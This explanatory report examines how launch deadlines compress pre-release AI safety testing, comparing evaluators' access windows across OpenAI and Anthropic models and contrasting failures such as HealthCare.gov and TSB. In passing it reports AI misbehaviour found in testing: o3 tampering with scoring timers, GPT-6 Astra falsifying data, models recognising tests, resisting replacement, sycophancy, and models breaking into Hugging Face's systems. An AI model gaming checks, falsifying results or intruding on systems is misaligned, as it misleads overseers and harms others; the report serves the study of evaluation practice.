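# How release deadlines shape which harms AI safety tests cover

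## What is tested before an AI model is released

AI companies test their models before releasing them. Testers give a new model math and programming problems, ask it for help with crimes and try to trick it. Near the end of testing, the company may let a small group of customers use the model. The results go to the company's leaders, who can release the model, change it first or hold it back. By then the company has often chosen a launch date, and anything testers have not observed by that date does not affect the decision.

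A release deadline limits testing for some harms more than others. Testers can learn in an afternoon whether a model will give instructions for a weapon, but they have to follow the same people for weeks to learn whether it makes lonely people lonelier.

An *evaluation* is a planned test of what a model can do or how it behaves, run to inform a decision. The *testing window* is the time between testers receiving a near-final version of a model and the model's release. *Coverage* is the set of harms that a testing programme could have detected, so a programme that tests only one harm has narrow coverage, however thoroughly it tests.

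### The sequence of checks

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), OpenAI described how it tests models before release. It had just withdrawn an update to GPT-4o for *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of truth or the user's interest. OpenAI said it had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, so the checks had to serve routine updates as well as new models.

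Testing requires a candidate model. To produce one, OpenAI trains a base model on examples of ideal answers, then has it write its own answers and scores them, so that it becomes more likely to give the kinds of answer that score highly. Staff often try many small changes to this training separately, then combine them and evaluate the combined model. A version saved before training is finished is called a *checkpoint*.

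In offline evaluations, staff test the candidate model without involving customers. They run it on stored sets of questions covering mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and treat the scores as a proxy for how useful people will find the model. In spot checks, which OpenAI's staff call "vibe checks", experienced model designers talk to the candidate at length. They know the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, and look for oddities that would not show up in a score.

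Safety evaluations deal mostly with direct harm by a malicious user, though OpenAI also tests answers to high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide or health. Models that may be among the most capable are also tested for the ability to cause severe harm, for instance through cyberattacks or biological weapons. They also undergo *red teaming*, in which people or programs deliberately try to make a model misbehave. OpenAI uses red teaming for risky new product features as well.

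The last step is a small *A/B test*, in which some users get the new version, others keep the old one, and the developer compares the two groups. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between paired answers, and patterns of use. These measure what people like, which sometimes includes flattery. An ordinary A/B test is also too brief to measure slow effects. A developer needs a *holdout group*, users kept on the old version for a long time, to measure those.

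OpenAI gives no duration for any of these stages, but the nature of each check suggests what limits its speed.

| Check | Who does the testing | What limits its speed | Effect of a bad result, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | OpenAI staff, using stored tests | Computing power | Counted in the launch decision |
| Spot checks | OpenAI's model designers | Staff hours | Counted in the decision, but OpenAI could overrule it |
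| Safety evaluations | OpenAI staff | Computing power and grading | Blocked a launch over misuse; mostly went on record for hallucination and deception |
| Severe-risk evaluations | OpenAI staff and outside specialists | Expert hours and length of access | Held up a launch until safeguards were in place |
| Red teaming | OpenAI staff and outside experts | Expert hours and length of access | Carried weight in the final decision |
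| A/B test | A small number of users | Days of ordinary use | Counted in the launch decision |

### Which results can stop a launch

Whether a test can block a release matters more than how many tests are run. A bad result on a *blocking evaluation* stops or delays a release, while results from other evaluations are only recorded. In May 2025, OpenAI's blocking evaluations were mostly about misuse. A model could do badly on a test for invented facts or deception without the result delaying its launch. OpenAI then promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the A/B results look good.

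The rules for the most severe risks are older and more formal. A *frontier safety framework* is a developer's published rules on which severe risks it tests for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI calls its version the Preparedness Framework. In a safety update for the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, OpenAI (2024) said that it would not release a model rated above "Medium" risk until safeguards had brought the rating back down. A developer whose model crosses a threshold therefore needs safeguards before release, but may lose no time if it already has them ready. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on November 17, 2026, is rated Critical for cybersecurity and High for AI self-improvement and for biological and chemical capabilities, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

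A threshold also needs a stated failing score. In one test under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives experts 16 hours to work on a hard scientific problem with a model's help. In the bacteriophage version, graders estimated that reproducing the results without Claude Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic decided that the model had not reached its second biology threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the decision but asked what higher number would have changed it. His question is fair, because without a stated failing score, a test blocks a release only if the people reading the result decide that it should.

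### Outside testers and the public record

An *external evaluator* is an organisation outside the developer that tests a model, usually under access terms the developer sets. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three arrangements. Some organisations run their own tests, often on early checkpoints. Others review OpenAI's methods. One such review lasted several weeks and covered the worst a malicious user could do with OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss models. Individual experts may try tasks from their field and report how much the model helped.

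Evaluators who test OpenAI's models sign non-disclosure agreements. OpenAI offers all of them payment, which never depends on the result, and it reviews and approves what they publish. The contract excerpts it has released classify findings from an unreleased model as confidential. An evaluator who found a problem, or ran out of time, would therefore need written approval to say so in public before the launch.

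Independent testing also covers some harms more than others. The independent tests that OpenAI lists concern biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement and scheming (a model covertly pursuing aims of its own). For mental health, OpenAI names advisory groups of physicians and well-being experts who help guide the company's work, which is different from testing a particular model before its launch.

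Outside testing can still lead a developer to change a model. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, had under three weeks to test GPT-6.2 Astra. It found that an early variant, with its separate biological filters switched off, rarely refused requests for help in evading screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every such request, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). Versions with the full production safeguards had refused these requests throughout.

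The public learns about pre-release testing mostly from the *system card*, a report that a developer publishes with a model, describing its safety tests and their results. As of May 2025, OpenAI wrote system cards for big launches. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that adoption of such documents is uneven and that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse a system. Cards also change after release. OpenAI corrected the health scores in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) nineteen days after publishing it, because the company had set up the evaluation wrongly.

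### How a launch date comes about

Testers advise on whether to launch a model but do not make the decision. Under the process OpenAI described in 2024, a Safety Advisory Group reviews reports on the model's capabilities and makes a recommendation, company leadership decides, and the board of directors oversees the decision. Leadership also has to weigh *release pressure*, which is anything that makes delay bad for the developer, such as a rival's launch, an announced date or a growth target.

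Release dates from autumn 2026 show some of the disadvantages of delay. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 is dated September 1, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on November 9, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed eight days later. These dates don't prove that either company timed its launch by the other's, but they suggest how briefly a developer can expect to have the newest model on the market. Delay also keeps customers on an inferior product. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) advertises output up to 30% faster than the previous version's, at a lower price.

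Expectations also build before a launch. Customers with early access tried Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic included their feedback in its announcement. Before the Astra launch, OpenAI said in a public update that it planned to make the model available "soon". Such a promise leaves more flexibility than a date would, but each one makes a late change of plan more awkward.

Developers do sometimes interrupt their work over a safety concern. When OpenAI concluded that Astra might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, it tightened its internal safeguards and, OpenAI reports, paused work that did not comply. In that case, staff had a written framework that set out what to look for and what they had to do if they found it.

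### Calendar time, tester hours and the range of harms

People who say that a company rushed its testing may mean that the testing took too few days, that testers spent too few hours on it in total (the nearest equivalent in automated testing is the number of runs), or that testers looked for too few kinds of harm. More of one of these does not make up for a lack of another.

A short test can include many runs and still cover a narrow range of harms. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI models, had only three days to test GPT-6 Astra, but it completed 30,000 runs of a single simulated research task. That volume exposed a rare fault, with Astra falsifying data in 17 of the 10,000 runs made under baseline conditions. The range was deliberately narrow, with six simulated environments all meant to bring out strategic deception or sabotage. According to OpenAI, Apollo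 judged that low rates of misbehaviour were weak evidence either way, because it had limited time and the model often remarked that it was being tested.

Extra testers can make up for a short testing window when a harm shows in a single exchange, but they help much less when it takes time to develop. A hundred people testing for eight hours each complete 800 hours of testing in one day, but each of them has used the model for only that day. Somebody who chats with a model for half an hour every evening for eight weeks spends just 28 hours with it, but those hours are spread over enough time for a slower harm to develop.

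A *slow-onset harm* appears only after repeated use over weeks or months. Suppose a man moves to a new city and talks to a chatbot each night. Every reply is kind and sensible, so a reviewer who read any one of the conversations might find nothing wrong. Two months later, he has stopped returning his friends' calls because the chatbot is easier company. This is *emotional reliance*, which means depending on a chatbot for comfort or company so much that it harms the user or displaces other people.

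Whether anyone looks for such a harm depends on choices made before testing begins. Ziosi and colleagues point out that the planning stage of risk management determines which kinds of impact get attention and how an organisation measures success. A longer testing period helps only if someone has decided to use it to look for such harms.

### What developers have added since 2025

System cards from late 2026 describe more checks than OpenAI described in May 2025, and some of these checks happen earlier. OpenAI now runs blocking evaluations of a model's alignment, meaning whether it acts as its developers intend, before staff can use Astra models widely as coding agents. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also has a section on review before internal deployment. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on internal deployment and lists separate evaluations for the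 High and Critical levels of biological capability. For Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic reported on the model's behaviour during pilot use and on an automated audit of its conduct. The section headings Mowshowitz reproduces also list tests by the research organisation METR and the UK government's AI Security Institute.

Another addition is deployment simulation. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff and had Astra redo the last step of each conversation, leaving the earlier steps unchanged, while another model imitated the responses of the software tools. An automated monitor flagged 34 of Astra's steps as seriously misaligned, compared with 73 for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. This method lets a developer sample a lot of realistic work in a short time, though OpenAI warns that its staff's coding differs from what customers do. Because Astra produces only the last step of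 each conversation, the method also reveals little about effects that build up over many steps.

The change in testing that comes closest to covering slow-onset harm is in mental health. In 2025 OpenAI had research on emotional reliance but had not made it part of the release process. For Astra, it ran long conversations with simulated users on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, in which the users responded to the model's answers, and measured the share of the model's messages that complied with OpenAI's policies. It also tested behaviour towards users under 18 in six areas, including emotional reliance. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all of these tests. Smaller releases now get similar attention. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), OpenAI's card for an October update, lists the simulated conversations and a separate mental-health benchmark. Anthropic also reports results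 on user wellbeing, mental health and child safety, for example in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5.

These tests cover a wider range of harms, and they fit into a short window because a simulated user can get through a long conversation quickly. But they measure only the model's messages, so they can't detect effects on a real user's life, such as no longer calling friends. OpenAI also gives no pass mark with the Astra results, so a reader cannot tell what score on emotional reliance would have delayed the launch.

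Some checking now continues after the launch date. *Post-deployment monitoring* means collecting evidence on a model's behaviour and effects once it is in use. For Astra, OpenAI extended its monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all outside use in which the model operates tools. That monitoring covers what the model does, not how its users are faring. Astra also had a *staged release*, in which a developer gives a model to successively larger groups and decides between stages whether to continue. Selected organisations got access first, and paying ChatGPT users were to follow within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026). A crash or a security hole can show up within days, but a dependence that takes two months to form would not show until long after the last group had access.

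## Finding out how long testers had at AI labs

Developers seldom publish how long testers had with a model, so anyone who wants to know has to piece it together from anonymous staff quoted in the press, outside evaluators' reports and the developer's own documents. These sources often give different figures for the same model, because people disagree or are counting different things.

miclchen's list in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* is a useful starting point and covers launches up to April 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so each entry is only as reliable as the document it quotes. The list leaves out many models because their developers disclosed that outsiders had tested them but not for how long.

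### Which dates to look for

GPT-5 has one of the fullest records. METR, a research organisation that measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own, received a first checkpoint on July 10, 2025, and had preliminary results on August 1. OpenAI released the model on August 7, exactly four weeks, or 20 working days, after METR first had access. METR described its evaluation as taking three weeks, which leaves out the last week between the preliminary results and the launch. Neither figure quite matches the testing window, because the first checkpoint may not have been close to the final model.

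An evaluator that got access seven days before a launch had at most seven days to test. It probably had fewer, because testers have to stop some days before the launch so that leaders have the findings when they decide whether to go ahead.

### GPT-4 and GPT-4o

Critics of later launches usually compare them with GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 after six months of testing. That figure comes from an April 2025 Financial Times report, which The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* and City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* both summarise. It fits OpenAI's own account, in which the company began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, about seven months before the launch, according to miclchen. OpenAI did not state how long any of them had access. Six months is therefore best read as the length of the whole programme,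 which makes it a poor comparison for the days that a single tester got with a later model, although both summaries present the two figures side by side.

The best-documented case of a compressed test is GPT-4o, launched on May 13, 2024. The Washington Post spoke to three people familiar with the launch, and the Sun Journal carried its article. GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its recently adopted Preparedness Framework. Leaders had set a May launch date, and OpenAI invited staff to a launch party before the severe-risk evaluations began. Testers then squeezed those evaluations into one week, despite complaints from employees. One of the three people said OpenAI had "basically failed at the process".

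Lindsey Held, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. She said OpenAI had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work and would allow more time in future. A representative of OpenAI's preparedness team, who spoke anonymously, said a week was enough to complete the tests, but admitted that the timing had been "squeezed" and that the team did not want to repeat the experience.

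The same representative described how his team prepared for such a short test. In April he and company leaders, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, agreed that if the results were alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team held dry runs in the weeks before the model arrived and booked human evaluators in several cities, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group that there would be little time to study the results.

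The fallback was a sensible precaution. Without it, if a test had produced an alarming result a few days before the launch, leaders would have had to ignore it or cancel an event to which they had already invited the staff. With a tested version in reserve, they could switch to it without moving the launch date. The plan could not have helped with a harm that both versions shared, or with one that nobody was testing for. The preparedness tests covered only catastrophes, which OpenAI defined as events that cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or kill or severely harm many people.

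The article gives strong evidence that the tests were rushed, but only weak evidence that testers left something out. Everyone quoted agrees that the tests took one week, though they disagree about whether that was acceptable. Nobody in the article names a test that the team skipped, and employees expected the model to pass.

Other testers had much longer with GPT-4o. OpenAI reported in the model's system card that red teamers had used successive versions since early March, roughly two and a half months before the launch. Both this figure and the one-week figure are accurate, because they describe different tests. A figure for testing time means little unless the reader also knows which harms the testers were looking for.

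### METR's caveats on o1-preview and o3

METR received OpenAI's o1-mini on August 28, 2024, and the stronger o1-preview on September 3. It finished testing on September 9, three days before the launch, so it had six days with o1-preview. METR found that the two models did no better than the best public model it had already evaluated, but could not confidently put an upper bound on their capabilities.

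METR tests a model inside a *scaffold*, the software that lets it use tools and work through a task in steps. Small changes to the scaffold improved the models' results substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable, so a few more days of adjustment might have raised the scores again. METR could therefore report only a minimum for what the models could do, but a developer needs to know the maximum to tell whether a model is below a danger threshold.

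Seven months later, the length of testing became the subject of a public dispute. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers days to evaluate o3, and City AM added that it was sometimes less than a week. One current tester called this "reckless". People involved also complained of thin resources and less thorough work. For example, according to The Decoder's summary, OpenAI had run one demanding misuse test only on older, less capable models. In that test, specialists train a model further on custom data to see how dangerous it could become in a field such as biology.

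OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who leads its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also said that no common standard required the extra training, and that the company followed best practice and documented its methods openly.

OpenAI and METR both reported a longer testing period than the newspaper did, at least for METR's own work. In its system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI reported that METR's work spanned 15 days, on earlier checkpoints. METR's report gives "only three weeks". The two figures agree if OpenAI was counting working days, which it did not specify. The newspaper's "days" may also be accurate, because other groups had early access too, including the American and British government institutes for AI safety, Apollo Research and the security company Pattern Labs,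 and OpenAI's own staff were also testing. The summaries do not identify which testers had only days.

METR had three weeks, and TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* (2025) quotes it as having worked "in a relatively short time" and with only simple scaffolds. METR estimated that o3 could complete tasks of about an hour and a half with 50% reliability. It expected that more effort would bring out better performance, so this estimate is again a minimum.

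The caveat is also relevant to OpenAI's argument about automation. A company with enough computing power can run and grade thousands of stored tests overnight. METR's difficulty was finding out how to get the best work from an unfamiliar model, which takes rounds of trying, reading and adjusting. Automation can shorten each round, but OpenAI published nothing to show that this had made up for the lost weeks.

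A short test can still turn up important problems. METR detected o3 cheating in about 1% of its attempts. In one task that asked it to speed up a program, o3 tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs, for instance by altering the timer. METR saw no sign that o3 was deliberately hiding its abilities, but OpenAI noted that such hiding would not necessarily be visible in the model's output.

### One week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5

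Anthropic, like OpenAI, has given outside evaluators little time. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that they had one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and one week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to public dates, the UK AI Security Institute got access to Sonnet 4.5 on Monday, September 22, 2025, and Anthropic released the model the following Monday. That left five working days to test the model and write up the findings. Charnock and colleagues say in a footnote that the institute and Apollo Research both had less than a week.

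Apollo and the UK institute both presented their findings as preliminary in Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025). Apollo reported that the model used strategic deception in none of Apollo's tests, compared with up to 12% for other models on some tasks. But in 58% of cases its output stated unambiguously that it was being tested, up from 22% for Claude Opus 4.1. Apollo could not rule out that the model behaved well partly because it recognised the tests. The UK institute found the model less inclined than its predecessors to protect itself from replacement. The institute had begun checking that result by varying the scenarios, and was still working to make its tests more realistic and rigorous.

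Anthropic acknowledged that the two groups had supplied their summaries "on fairly short notice", and it did not claim that a week was enough. It defended the results by writing that they matched its own understanding of the model and that the versions it had shared did not differ significantly from the final one. These are reasons to think that the testers examined the right model, but they don't show what the testers would have found with another three weeks.

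The outside testers spent their week on misalignment, meaning deception, sabotage and resistance to replacement. Anthropic's staff used single prompts and simulated conversations to test for sycophancy, including in replies to people who voiced delusional ideas. The public record for these models does not include the length of any test for emotional reliance.

### The EU's 20 business days

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025, contains the nearest thing to an official standard. Developers can sign the Code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio, Marietje Schaake and their colleagues chaired the groups responsible for the Code's safety chapter.

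Signatories promise to give evaluation teams enough time to design or adapt their tests, fix faults in them, run them and analyse the results. For example, the drafters write that "at least 20 business days is appropriate" for most systemic risks (large-scale dangers from the most capable models) and most evaluation methods.

This wording gives 20 days as an example of adequate time for "most" risks and methods, so a developer could argue that a familiar test needs less. Charnock and colleagues describe the 20 days as "appropriate" in one place and as a requirement of the Code in another, but the official text supports only the first description.

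The Code's drafters count preparation as well as testing in the four-week period. OpenAI's team had GPT-4o for one week but had rehearsed for several weeks beforehand, so by that measure the shortfall is less than three weeks. Rehearsals cannot replace all of the missing time, because a team can't learn how an unfamiliar model fails until it has the model.

The same standard applies to outside evaluators, whom signatories must normally involve. A developer can go without them in two cases.

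- The new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference must have been on sale before the safety chapter came out, or have gone through the full assessment, and the developer must know it well. The developer must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause the risk. The new model must score no higher on simple benchmarks, apart from small gains that do not materially raise the risk. There must also be no known difference, for example in its tendencies or safeguards, that would make it materially more dangerous.
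- The developer has looked early for qualified evaluators and failed to find any. A public call open for 20 business days would count as such a search. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The exception for similar models makes sense for minor updates, which would otherwise each need a new round of outside tests. Its weak point is the phrase "known difference", because a difference stays unknown if nobody tests for it. For example, an update can make a chatbot more flattering without changing its benchmark scores, as probably happened with the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

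The Code requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation. Public mental health appears only among the examples that developers must consider when they draw up their own lists of other risks. Testers would therefore get the 20 business days to study emotional reliance only if the developer had decided that the risk was systemic. Even then, 20 business days, or four weeks, may be too short to test for a harm that develops slowly.

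GPT-4o, o1-preview, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 all came out before the Code, so the 20 days are only a point of comparison for them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out afterwards, but its short testing period does not prove a breach, because the Code has exceptions and flexible wording.

### What more time would allow

Charnock and colleagues explain most fully why the number of days matters. With one to three weeks, evaluators can use existing prompts and public benchmarks, which tend to expose only obvious weaknesses. They usually lack the time to invent a new test, build a scaffold suited to the model or repeat runs that failed. With more than 20 business days, they can do all of this and repeat tests often enough to have confidence in the results.

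Giving testers more time also has drawbacks. The developer's staff have to supervise outsiders for longer, and the launch may slip. A model can also change so much in four weeks that the evaluators report on a version that no longer exists.

The paper describes three kinds of access that evaluators need: time, information about the model, and ways to examine it. With *black-box* access they can send prompts and read answers. *Grey-box* access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings and the ability to train it further on their own data, while *white-box* access opens the internal workings fully. The information can range from a few basic facts to the developer's full test reports. An evaluator may therefore learn less from a month of sending prompts than from two weeks with good tools and the developer's own results. Charnock and colleagues suggest black-box access and minimal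 information for minor updates, and progressively more of both as the jump in capability grows.

Their case for longer testing is plausible, but it does not show how much each additional week would help. They draw on published evaluation reports, earlier research and discussions with experts, and they assume that the number of testers stays the same.

### The dispute over GPT-5.2

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11, 2025, less than a month after GPT-5.1. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had responded to Google's November release of Gemini 3 Pro by declaring a "code red" that moved staff and computing power to ChatGPT. Many people concluded that OpenAI had rushed the release of GPT-5.2.

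Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's applications business, said the code red had helped with the release of GPT-5.2 but was not the reason it came out that week (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*). She said OpenAI had been building the model for many months, and executives added that selected customers had been testing it for several weeks. Kahn points out that this would mean the model was finished before the code red. In Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025), Simo also denies that the release was rushed and presents GPT-5.2 as safer than its predecessors, including on mental health and emotional reliance.

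However, *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo* (2025) and IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman's OpenAI Rushes GPT-5.2 to Market After 'Code Red'* (2025) both include a report that some employees had asked for a delay so they could improve the model. Neither account mentions safety tests, so the IBTimes UK headline about a rush to market is stronger than the evidence in the article.

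The published accounts, including OpenAI's reply, do not give the length of the safety tests for GPT-5.2. Simo supported her claim about emotional reliance with benchmark scores. OpenAI also reported views on coding and the use of software tools from customers with early access, including the legal software company Harvey, the note-taking app Notion and the retail platform Shopify. If these customers had a usable model for several weeks, safety testers could have had one too, but nobody said whether they did.

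### Outside access in 2026

Testing windows did not grow steadily after the EU published its Code. For Claude Opus 4.6, launched on February 5, 2026, miclchen lists three working days for the UK AI Security Institute and one week for the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Apollo Research received a first version of the model on January 24 and another on January 26. It then declined to give any formal assessment because developing the experiments it needed would have taken significant time.

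Apollo's decision is a useful signal for readers of system cards. An evaluator that runs out of time can publish weak results with caveats or decline to reach a verdict. If it declines, a hurried reader may notice only that the evaluator had access and assume that it approved the model.

SecureBio assessed two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 over eight days in April 2026, according to miclchen. Sometimes an evaluator gets no time before release. Ticong (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to selected American organisations in September without letting the UK institute test it first. The institute had tested the previous version, Mythos 5, and Ticong could not establish why Anthropic changed its approach. The institute may still get access later, but it can no longer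 influence the safeguards before launch.

Some evaluators now work inside the companies. One METR employee spent three weeks in March 2026 looking for weaknesses in the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several that the company had not known about. In July and August, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating an incident in which OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends making such access continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting embedded evaluators, in Anthropic's case on an ongoing basis.

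Evaluators who are always present would not have to start over before every launch. They could also see how much time a company's own testers get, which outsiders now learn mostly from leaks. However, the proposal focuses on how companies monitor, restrict and align the AI they use internally. Assessing effects on the public's mental health would require evaluators with a different assignment.

### Weighing staff, evaluators and company statements

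Anonymous employees are often the only source for what happened inside a company, including details a system card would leave out, such as a party invitation. But readers cannot tell which team these employees were on or whether their colleagues saw things the same way. The account of GPT-4o is unusually strong because the newspaper had three sources and a member of the team responsible for the tests confirmed the central fact. The number of days reported for o3 has no such confirmation. Several articles can also repeat one original report. The Decoder and City AM both rely on the Financial Times, so they count as one source.

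Evaluators usually give the most precise dates, and their caveats deserve weight because those caveats make their own results look less impressive. But evaluators are not neutral. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* (2026) states that METR accepts no payment for evaluations but does accept access and free use of models from developers. An organisation that needs access to the next model has a reason to keep its criticism mild, and it also has a professional interest in longer evaluations. Where possible, its dates should be compared with the developer's. The dates match for GPT-4.5. METR received a checkpoint a week before release, and OpenAI's system card gives seven days.

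A company knows exactly how long its testers had, so it matters whether it gives a number. Outsiders could compare a figure such as "15 days" with METR's account, but they cannot check whether a company cut corners unless they know what it had planned to do. Admissions are more informative than denials. OpenAI's representative, for example, had nothing to gain by exaggerating when he called the schedule squeezed. A reply may also fail to answer the complaint, as several weeks of trials by business customers do not show how long anyone tested GPT-5.2 for safety.

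The cases compare as follows with the EU's 20 business days.

| Model and launch | Time testers had | What was missing or uncertain | Developer's reply | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Six months for the whole programme | Length of each expert's access | None needed | Press report that fits OpenAI's recruitment date |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | One week for severe-risk tests, after several weeks of rehearsal; about two and a half months for red teaming | Time to study the results; no known skipped test | No corners cut, but a stressful launch | Strong: staff and company agree on the week |
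| o1-preview, September 2024 | Six days for METR | An upper bound on capability | None found | Strong: exact dates from METR |
| o3, April 2025 | "Days" for some testers; 15 days or three weeks for METR | Fuller attempts to bring out the model's abilities; extra training to test for misuse | Automation made testing more efficient | Strong for METR, weaker for the other testers |
| Claude Sonnet 4, May 2025 | One week for outside testers | Not specified | None found | Moderate: one paper, Charnock and colleagues |
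| GPT-5, August 2025 | 20 business days from first access to launch; three weeks of evaluation by METR | Whether access lasted until launch | None needed | Good: METR's dates, as listed by miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Five business days at most for the UK institute | Whether the model behaved well because it recognised the tests | Findings matched Anthropic's own | Strong: Anthropic published the access date |
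| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | Several weeks for business customers; unknown for safety testers | Length of the safety tests | Not rushed; many months of work | Weak on both sides |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Three business days for the UK institute | A formal assessment by Apollo | None found | Moderate: system card, as quoted by miclchen |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | None for the UK institute | The institute's entire pre-release test | None reported | Moderate: anonymous sources, as reported by Ticong |

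## What compressed testing left out in other software

AI labs' records show how many days testers had, but seldom what a longer test would have found. Failures in other software are better documented because governments, regulators and the companies investigated them afterwards. In four well-known cases, someone skipped a particular test or trial stage, and users soon had problems. The web browser Firefox is a counterexample, since its developers moved to a much faster release schedule without a clear loss of quality.

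### HealthCare.gov and the missing end-to-end test

HealthCare.gov is the website where Americans buy private health insurance if their state has no site of its own. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), a federal agency, opened it on October 1, 2013. That day 250,000 people tried to use it at once, about five times as many as expected, and outages began within two hours. Only six people managed to apply and choose a plan, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General (2017), the watchdog for CMS's parent department.

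CMS never completed the required *end-to-end test*, in which testers do everything a customer would do, from opening an account to choosing a plan, with all the connected systems running. Staff and contractors told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, that they had too little time for all the testing they needed (*Healthcare.gov*, 2015). CMS was still deciding in mid-2013 what the site had to do, so programmers delivered the parts late.

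One of the launch-day faults was the kind that an end-to-end test can expose. The contractor QSSI had built the system for creating accounts and checking identities, and it believed people could look at insurance plans without an account by using a separate browsing tool. CMS had postponed that tool shortly before the launch, and the tool would have required an account anyway. Every visitor therefore had to go through the account system, which was too small and blocked access to everything behind it. QSSI could have tested its own system thoroughly and still missed the problem, because it underestimated how many people would use it.

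CMS did run a limited load test, which measures how many people can use a system at once, but only on September 26. The site could support far fewer users than planned. CMS asked another contractor to double the computing capacity within 72 hours, and the contractor flew in equipment from around the world. An official then told the head of CMS that capacity was no longer a critical problem. After the launch, CMS discovered that the software sometimes queried its database more than 100 times for an operation that needed one or two queries. Because the test was run so late, CMS learned of the shortage but had no time to find its cause.

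Testers also need time to fix the defects they find. In September 2013, an independent review found 45 critical and 324 serious errors in the code of the main enrolment system. CMS officials told GAO that they had left some defects unfixed to meet the deadline. Even completed tests were hard to interpret, because 25 of the 33 test plans for the two main systems lacked detailed pass/fail criteria.

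The law required insurance coverage to begin by January 1, 2014. It did not require the website to open on October 1, though some staff believed it did. CMS leaders never seriously discussed a delay, even though the agency had launched an earlier website, for Medicare drug coverage, three weeks late. The White House had publicly committed to October 1, and some officials feared that missing it would help opponents in Congress repeal the law.

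The site was down about 60% of the time during some weeks of October. By the end of November it was working more than 90% of the time. By the end of the first enrolment period, 5.4 million people had chosen a plan through the federal marketplace. The estimated value of six main contracts rose from $464 million to $824 million. That increase includes the cost of work CMS added along the way, so it overstates the cost of the failed launch.

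The HHS Office of Inspector General considered the lack of clear leadership the most critical failing in the HealthCare.gov launch. It also found that CMS had spent too long on policy, leaving too little time to build the site. Testers ran out of time partly because of decisions others had made years earlier.

### TSB and the load test on one data centre

TSB, a British bank with 5.2 million customers, moved most of its business to a new computer system over the weekend of April 20–22, 2018. It had been renting its old system from Lloyds, its former owner. Sabadell, the Spanish bank that now owned TSB, had its subsidiary SABIS build the replacement. TSB could not return to the Lloyds system if the move went badly.

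The new system ran in two data centres that shared the work. A device called a load balancer was supposed to keep each customer connected to one centre until they logged out. After the move, a configuration error sent some customers' requests to the other centre, which had no record of their login. These customers saw a message saying their session had expired. The Financial Conduct Authority concluded in its *Final Notice* (2022) that a load test using both centres together would probably have exposed the fault.

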